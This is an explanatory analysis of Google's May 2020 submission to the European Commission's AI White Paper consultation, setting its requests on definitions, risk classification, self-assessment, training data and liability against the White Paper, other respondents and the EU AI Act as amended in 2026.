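# Google's 2020 Submission to the EU Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

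## What the Commission proposed in February 2020

On 28 May 2020, Google sent the European Commission a 45-page response to its plans for regulating artificial intelligence. Foo (2020) reported for Reuters that the main message was that the EU should govern AI through existing laws rather than new ones. People still read the submission because it predates any EU proposal for a general AI law, so they can compare what a leading developer asked for with the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

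The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. A white paper has no legal force. The Commission uses one to set out options and collect comments before it decides whether to propose a law. One half of this white paper dealt with research, skills and investment. Google applauded that half in *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*, the blog post that announced its submission. The other half dealt with regulation.

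In the White Paper, the European Commission took the position that existing laws on data protection, equal treatment, consumer rights and product safety already applied to companies using AI. But it saw gaps in these laws and problems with enforcing them. When an AI system is opaque, it is hard for an authority or an injured person to show that anybody broke a rule. General EU product safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. It also dealt mostly with risks present when a product goes on sale, while an AI system can change later through updates or further learning. The Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed" in addition to changes to existing laws. It also feared that member states would otherwise take separate approaches and fragment the EU's internal market. Malta, for example, already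 had a voluntary certification system for AI.

The Commission left the legal definition of AI open. It named data and algorithms as the main elements, cited two earlier definitions, and said the legal definition should be flexible enough to allow for technical progress and precise enough to give legal certainty. Google pressed the Commission on the definition in its May submission.

### Which AI counted as high-risk

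The European Commission proposed applying the new mandatory requirements only to high-risk AI. An application would normally have to meet two tests to count as high-risk.

The first test concerned the sector. The law would contain an exhaustive list of sectors where significant risks are likely, and the Commission would review the list from time to time. Its examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security. The second test concerned the use, because not every use of AI in a listed sector carries significant risk. The Commission gave the example of hospital appointment scheduling, where a flaw would not normally justify legislation. An application would meet the second test if, for instance, it had legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights, if it could cause injury, death or significant damage,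 or if the people affected could not reasonably avoid its effects.

As an exception, some uses of AI would count as high-risk in any sector. These included recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights, so a clothing chain that screened job applicants with AI would fall under the rules even if retail was not on the list of high-risk sectors. They also included remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance technologies. The Commission defined remote biometric identification as identifying many people at a distance in a public space by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. It distinguished this from authentication, such as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph.

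The Commission gave these uses as examples and said it might consider others affecting consumer rights. The two tests alone would have given the rules a fairly narrow and predictable scope. But because the set of exceptions was open, a company could not be sure its product was exempt just because its sector was not listed.

### Requirements and conformity assessment

For high-risk AI the European Commission suggested requirements of six kinds:

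- training data broad enough to cover the situations in which a system could become dangerous, and representative enough to prevent unlawful discrimination;
- records of how the developer selected the data and built and tested the system and, in certain justified cases, the data sets themselves;
- information for deployers about the system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy, and a notice to people who might not realise that they are dealing with a machine;
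- robustness and accuracy, including reproducible results and resilience against attack;
- human oversight, which could mean a person who approves each decision beforehand, a person who can review it afterwards, a stop button, or operating limits set at the design stage;
- special conditions for particular uses such as remote biometric identification.

Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. That is usually the developer (the "provider" in the AI Act) for a flaw in development, but it may be the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, for a risk that arises in use. The duties would also bind companies established outside the EU, including Google, if they offered AI products or services inside it.

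The Commission considered an "objective, prior conformity assessment" necessary to check compliance. This is a check, made before a product goes on the market, that it meets its legal requirements. Lawyers call such checks *ex ante*, and those made after release *ex post*. The assessment could involve testing, inspection or certification, and assessors might examine the algorithms and the data sets used in development. The developer would have to remedy any shortcomings in the training data, for instance by retraining the system in the EU. A system that kept learning might need repeated assessments. The Commission did not intend these assessments to replace ex post enforcement, and national authorities would keep the power to investigate systems already in use.

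The White Paper proposed building checks on high-risk AI into the "conformity assessment mechanisms that already exist" for many other products. The EU might need to set up a similar mechanism only where none existed. Three months later, Google asked for assessment through existing sectoral review, which was close to what the Commission had already published. The later appearance of this approach in the law is therefore not evidence that Google put it there.

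The idea also had support outside industry. The Scottish Government, in its reply to the consultation, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, "fully" agreed that the assessments should form part of existing mechanisms. But it considered the proposed requirements relevant to all AI, high-risk or not, which is a much wider scope than Google wanted.

The main room for disagreement was in cases with no existing assessment mechanism. For these, the European Commission leaned towards outside assessors. It suggested that member states could designate independent bodies to carry out the assessments, and argued that independence would increase trust. But it did not rule out self-assessment by developers. It planned to build on the EU's general procedures for product conformity, some of which manufacturers carry out without an outside body.

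The Commission suggested a voluntary label for AI that was not high-risk. A developer or deployer could meet the mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, or a similar set written for the label, and receive a quality mark to show customers. The requirements would bind anyone who joined the scheme.

### Safety and liability

The European Commission published its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) alongside the White Paper. It concluded that product safety law already protected people against all kinds of risk from a product, and that explicit provisions on matters such as faulty data, opacity and stand-alone software could make the law more certain.

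Liability, or who pays when something goes wrong, was the more contentious part. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a producer is strictly liable for damage caused by a defective product, which means the injured person need not prove that the producer was at fault. That person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, and the Commission pointed out in the White Paper that this may be difficult with a product such as a self-driving car. Claims against anyone else usually depend on national law and require proof of fault, which is harder to provide when nobody can trace how a system reached its decision.

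The Commission's principle was that people harmed where AI was involved should have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. It had not decided how to achieve this, so Google was responding to a list of options on liability rather than a draft rule. The Commission mentioned amending the Directive and further harmonising national rules, and it asked for views on whether to ease the burden of proof on claimants.

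### Google's position before the White Paper

Google had already published most of its views in 2019, in *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*. The company asked governments for guidance on explainability, fairness, safety, human involvement and liability. It was confident that existing governance structures would suffice "in the vast majority of instances", but it did not oppose all new rules. It proposed that people always be meaningfully involved in judgments of criminality, and it thought that leaving some contentious uses to companies alone would be undemocratic.

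Google's 2019 paper recommended self-assessment for safety certification, "similar to CE marks", except in sectors with their own procedures, such as medical devices. Manufacturers put CE marks on products sold in Europe to declare conformity. If concerns arose later, existing sectoral bodies could demand documentation and make independent checks.

Google advised caution on liability. It argued that strict liability could make anyone involved in building an AI system answerable for problems they had not known about and could not influence, which would discourage innovation and competition. It wanted general liability law changed only after thorough research had shown that existing law failed. If lawmakers wanted strict liability for AI used to choose medical treatments, Google said, they should amend the medical device rules and leave the general law alone. Google's objection to strict liability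 has some force against a regime that spreads liability over everyone in a supply chain, but less against the narrower step of easing the burden of proof, one of the options the Commission raised a year later.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, presented a shorter version of this in Brussels on 20 January 2020, a month before the White Paper came out. At an event held by the think tank Bruegel, he said there was "no question in my mind" that AI needed regulation. Drozdiak (2020), in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’*, reported that Pichai named the EU's data protection law and its medical device rules as foundations, and accepted the need for new rules on self-driving cars. He called for a "proportionate approach" but made no specific proposals, according to *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), an Associated Press story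 published by PBS. He was due to meet Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of the AI plans, the same day.

The Commission had drafted its sector-based approach before Pichai gave his speech, so the White Paper was probably not a response to this visit. Bloomberg had already obtained an early draft of the Commission's plans, which Drozdiak noted contained possible binding requirements for "high-risk sectors" such as healthcare and transport. Google may, however, have spoken to officials earlier.

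### Who answered the consultation

The Commission first asked for comments by 19 May 2020, then extended the deadline to 14 June (IIEA, *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper*, 2020). Google filed during the extension. The fullest analysis of the replies, *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), covers 505 of the 1,216 contributions. It leaves out 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from organisations outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the 505, businesses and business associations supplied 201, NGOs 109 and academic institutions 85. The rest came from trade unions, public authorities and others.

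Tallberg and colleagues built two scales from 1 to 5 using answers to the Commission's multiple-choice questionnaire. For concern about AI, they averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about possible harms: danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable actions, difficulty in getting compensation, and inaccuracy. For preferred stringency, they averaged six answers on the importance of mandatory rules on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. The group scores below are predictions from a statistical model, which was fitted to a little over 400 responses because not everyone answered every question.

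| Group | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was the least worried group and wanted the lightest rules, but its stringency score of 4.18 was still between "important" and "very important". The typical business respondent therefore supported mandatory requirements and differed from the typical NGO by about half a point. Technology companies scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

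None of these numbers is a score for Google, because Tallberg and colleagues excluded most respondents from outside the EU and reported scores for groups, not single companies. They did keep a few multinationals that gave an EU address, such as Fujitsu, which appears under Belgium. The gap between business and the other groups persisted when they added the non-EU organisations back in, so Google's home country is no reason to expect it to be an exception. But the scale doesn't measure much of what Google cared about. The six stringency questions covered what the rules should require but not who should check compliance, so a company could answer 5 to all six and still want to assess its own products.

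The written comments address that dispute more directly. The Computer & Communication Industry Association Europe, a trade body, warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", almost the same words Google had used in 2019. PICUM, a Brussels NGO that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, rejected self-regulation and wanted "a trusted external actor" to evaluate compliance.

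## What Google asked for in May 2020

The response appears under 28 May 2020 in Google's *Policy perspectives*, its list of papers and filings. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, summarised it in a blog post that day, and reporters quoted from its 45 pages. The blog post and news reports are second-hand evidence of the full text, because Google selected what to summarise and reporters quoted the lines they found newsworthy.

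The accounts differ in tone. In the blog post, Google supported the goal of a framework that would create trust, appreciated the Commission's "proportionate, risk-based approach" and offered "a couple of suggestions". Foo summarised the submission as a call for existing laws instead of new ones. *Google responds to European Commission's call for responsible AI* (2020), a wire story in Business Insider India that drew on the blog post, reported that Google backed the Commission's plans for AI skills.

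The passages that Foo quoted are milder than the summary. Google wrote that many existing rules were "technology neutral" and broad enough to apply to AI, but that it was worth looking for gaps "in the context of specific concrete problems". It wanted the EU to fill any gaps with principles-based rules that built on existing legislation. So Google accepted some new rules, provided that somebody first showed a need for them. The larger difference is that the blog post doesn't discuss the definition of AI, training data or liability. Google's language in the submission was sharpest on the definition and liability.

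### The definition of AI

Google called a clear definition of AI a "critical foundational element" of regulation, according to the news site Rappler. It complained that the Commission's definition "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope" and asked for a narrower one to avoid over-regulation. Neither Rappler nor Foo quoted any alternative wording.

Other businesses made the same complaint. Keidanren, Japan's business federation, told the Commission on 10 June that its definition of AI covered a wide range of information systems, including some whose decisions are not opaque. Keidanren also conceded that no precise definition had yet gained general acceptance.

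A broad definition would have done less damage than Google's phrase suggests, because the mandatory requirements applied only to high-risk uses. A clothing chain's stock-control software could have counted as AI without facing any new requirements. The definition mattered more within the high-risk categories. For example, an employer might rank job applicants with a fixed formula based on exam grades and years of experience. That formula would be high-risk AI under a broad definition but ordinary software under one limited to machine learning, where a program derives its rules from data, even though it could reject the same applicants as a machine-learning system.

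Google wrote in *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020) that many "AI issues" are common to any complex software that retailers, banks and insurers already use. It was arguing for regulating applications of AI rather than the underlying computer science. But the argument also counts against the company's own request, because if the problems are the same, a narrow definition of AI will leave out some of the software that causes them.

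### What "nuanced" meant

In the blog post, Google asked for a "more carefully nuanced definition" of high-risk AI but did not explain how the definition should change. It gave more detail in a later, undated paper, *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, which asked regulators to consider how likely a harm is as well as how severe, and to count the benefits society loses when it does not use AI.

Google used five grades of severity and five of likelihood, giving 25 combinations. It gave three examples that could qualify as high-risk: a major harm that is likely, a catastrophic harm that is very unlikely, and a minor harm that is very likely. If making a harm more severe or more likely never lowers its risk ranking, six more combinations must qualify. The table marks Google's examples as "named" and these six as "implied".

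| Severity of harm | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | named | implied | implied | implied | implied |
| Major | open | open | open | named | implied |
| Moderate | open | open | open | open | implied |
| Minor | open | open | open | open | named |
| Negligible | open | open | open | open | open |

Google left the line between high and lower risk to official guidance, so each of the 16 open cells could be classed as either. They include major harms that are possible but not likely, and many medical and transport systems might fall there.

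Google's test is wider than the White Paper's in some places because it has no list of sectors, so a minor but very likely harm could count in any industry. Google's example of a higher-risk use in a seemingly low-risk activity was discriminatory profiling in online shopping. Both tests would spare harmless uses in sensitive sectors, such as email software in a police force, since the White Paper's looks at the use as well as the sector. The Scottish Government also had doubts about the White Paper's test, finding it clear but thinking its simplicity might cause difficulty with complex uses.

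The harm from not using AI is hard to fit into a definition of high risk. Google argued that it may be irresponsible not to use an imperfect system that does better than current practice at a life-saving task. This justifies allowing the system, but not exempting it from assessment, because regulators need tests to find out whether it does better.

Google also wanted the level of risk to depend on safeguards, including human control, how easily people could spot and reverse errors, and the internal governance of the organisation using the system. Researchers at Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen opposed this in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2020), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They argued that the assessment itself should cover human control and internal governance, but that neither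 should affect whether a use was high-risk. Their argument is stronger, since a company could otherwise avoid an outside check by describing safeguards that no outsider had checked.

The researchers did suggest several tiers of risk, as in EU medical device law, and more scrutiny for systems that affect tens of millions of people.

Belfield and colleagues do not mention Google's submission, but some of their recommendations respond almost phrase by phrase to passages that appear in Google's later paper. Both documents discuss, for example, confidential piloting before assessment and inputs or outputs that fall outside a predefined "safe" range. The researchers' response is dated 15 June 2020, so Google had probably made these arguments by then, likely in its submission. The later paper is therefore a reasonable guide to Google's thinking in May, though it does not prove that the submission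 contained the grid.

### Existing review first, self-assessment for the rest

In the blog post, Google objected that the Commission's upfront checks would rest on "forecasted rather than actual use cases". It recommended expanding existing due diligence and regulatory review processes to cover AI, which would avoid duplication and probably speed up implementation. In its 2020 framework paper, Google added that existing regulators have relevant expertise, since health agencies know medical devices and energy regulators know energy production. It accepted that they might need more resources, including technical staff. The White Paper had already proposed using existing mechanisms, so Google and the Commission disagreed little up to this point.

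For high-risk AI that no existing rules obviously covered, the Commission leaned towards independent assessors. Google instead wanted authorities to publish clear "due diligence" criteria for companies to use in assessing their own systems before release. Companies would document the risks and how they had reduced them, and the process "could also include further scrutiny after launch".

The later paper repeats this passage almost word for word. In it, Google also suggested that regulators could see the documents on demand, or that companies could file them confidentially with a certification body. Independent auditors would also periodically check how an organisation manages its AI work: whether its goals are appropriate, whether it has the structures to meet them, and whether it can find and correct problems. These audits would be a real outside check, but they would certify the organisation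 and its procedures, while the independent bodies in the White Paper would assess the product.

Software that marks suspected tumours on hospital scans, for example, would be high-risk under the White Paper, because healthcare is a listed sector and a missed tumour can kill. The developer would have to meet the new requirements, and the EU would build a check for compliance into the existing procedure for medical devices. The software would go through much the same procedure under Google's scheme.

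The standard the system must meet remains in dispute. In the later paper, Google wanted regulators to compare AI with current practice instead of expecting perfection. It would accept lower accuracy in some cases, such as medical screening in a crisis with too few qualified people. It added that higher overall accuracy might not be enough if the system did significantly worse for certain groups. The Commission also wanted requirements on the training data, so good test results alone would not have been sufficient.

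The other example is software that ranks job applicants for a clothing chain, which the White Paper counted as a high-risk use. The Commission listed discrimination in access to employment among the possible harms, and the Scottish Government agreed that the listed harms were relevant. EU law did not require any authority to approve hiring software before an employer used it, so this product would have needed a new mechanism.

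Under Google's scheme, the result depends on whether existing rules "obviously" cover the software. Discrimination law applies to hiring whether a manager or a program ranks the applicants. Google wrote in the later paper that new rules may be unnecessary where discrimination law provides clear guidelines and accountability, and gave lending as an example. If regulators reasoned the same way about hiring, the software might need no new assessment. If they saw a gap, the organisation using the AI, here the clothing chain, would have to do the assessment. Either way, no outside body would have to test the software before the chain used it.

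A rejected applicant could still bring a claim, but the system's opacity would make a breach hard to prove. Google addresses part of this problem in its later paper, saying that people should easily be able to discover when AI plays a substantive role in a decision. But an applicant who learns that software ranked her still doesn't know how it ranked the other applicants, and she would need that information to show discrimination.

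### Whether gaps in existing law are rare

Google's scheme looks modest if self-assessment is a fallback for unusual cases. In the blog post, Google called these cases "(probably) rare" but gave no figures. The claim is plausible if it means only that some law applies to most uses of AI, since data protection and equal treatment law apply in almost every sector.

The case for assessment before release, though, depends on whether an existing body already reviews the product. Rules for products such as medical devices provide for such a review. Several of the White Paper's main examples had nothing comparable, including recruitment, social security decisions and remote biometric identification.

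The Commission faced this division when it drafted the AI Act. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one group of high-risk systems in the proposal consisted of products, or safety components of products, under 12 product safety regimes that required outside assessment, including those for medical devices, toys and machinery. The Commission had to list other uses separately, such as remote biometric identification. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls the systems in this second group "stand-alone" because their high-risk status comes from their use, not from a regulated product.

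None of this shows how many AI systems undergo prior review as regulated products, and they may well outnumber those that don't. But the systems without prior review form a whole class of high-risk AI, including those used in decisions about jobs and benefits, so Google's word "rare" understates how much would have depended on self-assessment. Google acknowledged in the later paper that some AI systems may have unfair effects that existing laws do not anticipate.

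### The case for independent assessors

Belfield and colleagues urged the Commission to keep assessment by independent testing centres and "not water it down". They agreed with Google that new requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, and that some scrutiny should continue after release. But they thought existing legislation could not adequately deal with the dangers, and that self-assessment could not make AI trustworthy.

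In the blog post, Google wrote that its approach would encourage companies, "especially smaller ones", to launch new services. The researchers replied, in effect, that self-assessment puts small companies at a disadvantage, because each has to build its own assessment system. A testing centre could share its expertise with all of them and advise them before, during and after the assessment. Which approach would be better for small companies probably depends on what the centres would charge and how long they would take. Neither side offered cost estimates.

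They also argued that developers often lack expertise in the risks their systems could cause. This argument is persuasive for the hiring software, whose developer may know a lot about ranking but little about employment discrimination. It is less persuasive for a specialised medical company, but in that case the two schemes hardly differ.

Finally, the researchers named Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon as examples of failed self-assessment, but did not explain what had happened. Volkswagen is an awkward choice, because it programmed its cars to cheat official emissions tests. Independent assessors can also be deceived, which is a reason for the checks after release that both Google and the researchers accepted.

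### Training data

Google told the Commission that regulators should work closely with AI practitioners instead of imposing mandatory requirements on matters such as training data. Foo reported that Google opposed such requirements on the grounds that they clash with privacy and copyright law and hinder the quick use of AI in a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

The later paper explains the clash. In it, Google was concerned with rules that would make companies disclose or share their data sets. A developer may be allowed to use copyrighted material only because its copies are temporary, so having to keep and share them could make the developer break the law. A business client may have forbidden the developer to keep its data. Giving outsiders access could require a central log or prevent data from being deleted, which would weaken privacy. A company that builds on an open-source model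 may have no reliable way of knowing what data was used to train it.

These practical objections to keeping and handing over data are weaker against the Commission's other demand, that training data be broad and representative. But that demand can conflict with privacy, because a developer may need personal details such as ethnicity to check whether a data set represents everybody. Google noted in its 2020 framework paper that using less identifying data protects privacy but can produce results biased against underrepresented groups. It also warned that limiting developers to data approved in one jurisdiction could make AI applications less diverse.

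Belfield and colleagues wanted to keep the requirements on both data quality and records, and wrote that companies "can and should" meet them in ways that respect data protection and copyright law. They did not explain how to resolve each difficulty Google raised, but they narrowed the dispute. They thought an assessor could in many cases test the finished system against clear benchmarks, and would need the training data only in some. The White Paper's proposal on keeping data sets was similarly limited. The EU also writes its own copyright and data protection laws, so it could create exceptions where a safety check needed them.

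The pandemic argument is weaker. Speed matters in an emergency, but a diagnostic tool trained hurriedly on scans from a few hospitals may fail on patients elsewhere. The requirement for broad data was meant to prevent that kind of failure.

### Liability

Google asked the Commission to keep the existing liability framework and to be wary of expanding it. In the submission, as quoted by Rappler, Google warned that "such a dramatic and unprecedented expansion" would constrain innovation and "disproportionately hinder European SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). Google made much the same argument in its comments on liability in July 2021.

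This language is strong, given that one of the listed options was only to ease the burden of proof. The argument about small companies is also incomplete because it leaves out those that buy AI systems. A stricter regime would expose small developers to more claims, but it might also make it easier for a small company that buys a faulty system to recover its losses from the supplier.

Google's position on liability also weakens its case for self-assessment. If a company assesses its own product before release, other people depend more on regulators' investigations and injured people's lawsuits afterwards. The threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to assess itself honestly. That threat is weakest when a product is too opaque for the claimant to prove fault or a defect, and Google asked the Commission to leave the liability rules for those cases unchanged.

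## How the requests compare with the law adopted since

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, eleven months after Google filed its submission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, negotiated changes for about three years. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Parliament and the Council amended it in July 2026.

| Google's request | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | December 2026 |
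|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of AI | Broad (Article 3(1) and a list of techniques) | Narrower (Article 3(1)) | Unchanged |
| More nuanced high-risk category | Fixed list of uses (Annex III) | Same areas, with an exemption (Article 6(3)) | Exemption kept, "safety component" narrowed |
| Assessment through sectoral review | Yes, for regulated products (Article 43(3)) | Yes | Yes, with less overlap |
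| Self-assessment elsewhere | Yes, except for some biometrics (Article 43(1)–(2)) | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 |
| No mandatory rules on training data | Rejected (Article 10) | Rejected, but wording softened | Still rejected; duties start in December 2027 |
| No expansion of liability | Outside the proposal | Separate directive covers software | Directive due on 9 December; second proposal withdrawn |

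### The definition of AI

Article 3(1) of the 2021 proposal defined AI more broadly than Google had wanted. It covered software built with any of a list of techniques and able to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list included not only machine learning but also logic-based methods, statistical approaches and optimisation. Plenty of ordinary business software uses statistics, so Google could have made almost the same complaint as in 2020.

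Parliament and the Council dropped the list. Article 3(1) now covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce an output. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover an employer's fixed formula for ranking applicants, but it does cover a machine-learning system that rejects the same people.

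The definition still covers more than machine learning. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists expert systems and systems that use search and optimisation among the types of AI that outside bodies may assess. It is unclear how close this comes to the wording Google wanted.

### Which systems are high-risk

The White Paper combined a list of sectors with a test of each use to identify high-risk AI. In 2021 the Commission replaced this with two ways for a system to qualify as high-risk, and both remain in the AI Act.

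Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law for that product's sector requires an outside assessment of the product. The software that marks suspected tumours on hospital scans meets this test because EU medical device rules normally require an outside assessor for diagnostic software. Under Article 6(2), AI is high-risk if Annex III lists its use. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The clothing chain's hiring software falls under employment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

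The 2021 proposal classified every system with a listed use as high-risk. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added an exemption, Article 6(3), for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, flags departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. For example, a program that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify. A listed system that profiles people, such as a program that ranks job applicants, is always high-risk.

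The developer itself decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before release, and national authorities can ask to see that reasoning. The developer must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

Two ideas from Google's later recommendations paper also appear in the Act. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and under Article 7 the Commission must consider a system's benefits before adding its use to Annex III. But Article 7 governs changes to the annex, so a company can't exempt its own product by showing that society would lose something without it.

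### Who does the assessment

The law meets Google's requests on assessment more fully than the others. For regulated products, Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to the assessment that sectoral law already prescribes. The developer of the tumour software goes through the medical device procedure, and the assessor checks the software's data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight along with the rest of the device.

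For Annex III uses other than biometrics, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, the Act's term for self-assessment. The developer of the hiring software checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches a CE mark. No outside body has to test the software before the clothing chain uses it. The White Paper had leaned towards independent assessors for such cases, so the Act moved towards Google's position. This may change, since Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to these Annex III uses.

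Biometric systems are a partial exception. Under Article 43(1), their developers may choose self-assessment if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications, and otherwise need an outside assessor. If those standards and specifications are still unavailable when the rules take effect, these developers will all need an outside assessor.

Self-assessment under the Act is also stricter than the version Google described. Google wanted authorities to publish "due diligence" criteria, whereas the Act sets binding requirements for developers. Large companies that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Employers must tell job applicants when they use a high-risk system in hiring decisions (Article 26(11)), and rejected applicants can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article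 86). That explanation may still not reveal how the software ranked the other applicants.

### A general law, data requirements and bans

Google mainly argued in 2020 that the EU should use existing laws and fill specific gaps. In the impact assessment for its proposal, the Commission rejected a sector-by-sector approach. It chose a law that applies across industries, with the heaviest duties on high-risk AI. Parliament later added rules for general-purpose AI, which were not part of the 2020 debate.

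Google also did not get what it asked for on training data. Article 10 of the proposal required the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Hardly any large data set is free of errors, and the 2024 Act relaxed the duty without removing it. The Act requires data that are "sufficiently representative" and as error-free and complete as possible. Under Annex VII, outside assessors can also obtain full access to the data sets where their work requires it, although Google had warned that giving outsiders access could weaken privacy.

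The law addresses the conflict between privacy and representative data. The 2024 Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal details, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. Anyone relying on it must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also not share the details, and must delete them after correcting the bias.

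The Commission did not list banned uses in the White Paper. Article 5 of the 2021 proposal prohibited four kinds of practice, including social scoring by public authorities. The 2024 Act prohibited eight, and the European Commission now counts nine. The ninth covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and took effect on 2 December 2026. In its blog post, Google neither asked for any of these bans nor argued against banning uses of AI. Google mentioned its commitment not to design AI for mass surveillance, but it could revise that commitment at any time, and the commitment did not bind its competitors.

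### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Official Journal published the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July. The regulation entered into force three days later.

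The AI Act is now binding law, but its high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, such as tumour software. Hiring software will therefore come under the requirements eight months before tumour software.

Older systems may remain exempt for longer. If the developer puts the first unit of its hiring software on the market before 2 December 2027, Article 111(2) exempts that software from the requirements until its design changes significantly, even if the developer keeps selling new units. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers.

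The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. A developer that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

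The Omnibus also gave sectoral law a larger role:

- AI that serves only user assistance, convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1a) and (1b)). Software that merely shortens a scanner's processing time could benefit.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the Act (Article 2(13)).
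- A manufacturer that may rely on standards instead of an outside assessor under its sectoral law keeps that option when its product contains high-risk AI, provided that the standards it applies also cover the AI requirements (Article 43(3)).
- Machinery moves out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

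All of this resembles Google's 2020 argument against duplication. But medical devices remain under the Act's requirements, so the route for the tumour software stays much the same.

Trade unionists criticised the machinery change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not apply the emergency brake. They object that workers must wait for the Commission to transfer the safeguards, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. If the Commission meets its deadline, the new machinery requirements will start on the same day as those for other regulated products. The concern is reasonable, but workers would lose protection only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules.

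Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the Omnibus for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description fits the changes for hiring software fairly well, since the Omnibus postponed the obligations by 16 months and left most of them intact.

### Liability for software

After proposing the AI Act, the Commission consulted separately on liability. Google replied in July 2021 with its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*. It argued mainly that developers cannot remove every bug from complex code, however carefully they test it, and that they might stop releasing almost all software in Europe if they were strictly liable for any bug. Google also argued that strict liability for updates would discourage companies from repairing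 products already in use.

Google also wanted the Commission to measure the AI Act's effect before changing liability law, and then to change it only to address problems that persisted. It argued that the documentation, record-keeping and information for users that the Act would require should make it easier to trace what went wrong.

Google offered some compromises that were more flexible than its 2020 request to keep the existing framework. It would accept treating software as a "quasi-product" if people used it like a product and it could cause physical damage, as with medical device software. It would also accept changing the burden of proving causation where a particular AI system's properties made proof unreasonably hard.

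The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, went further. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used online, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by a later update, or by the lack of a safety update, if updates were within its control.

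The Directive imposes strict liability for a bug only if the claimant shows that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that this caused death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A misplaced button is rarely a safety defect. Google's warning about updates is also weaker, because a manufacturer should not be liable when the owner fails to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied. Google's example of a student who fails a class after a crash destroys a term paper is stronger. The Directive covers destroyed personal data and the material losses that result, so such a claim is conceivable, though the student would still have to prove a defect and a causal link.

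The Directive's rules on proof are fairly close to Google's compromise. Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The presumption could help a patient whose tumour the software missed, though the manufacturer can still rebut it. Under Article 9, courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

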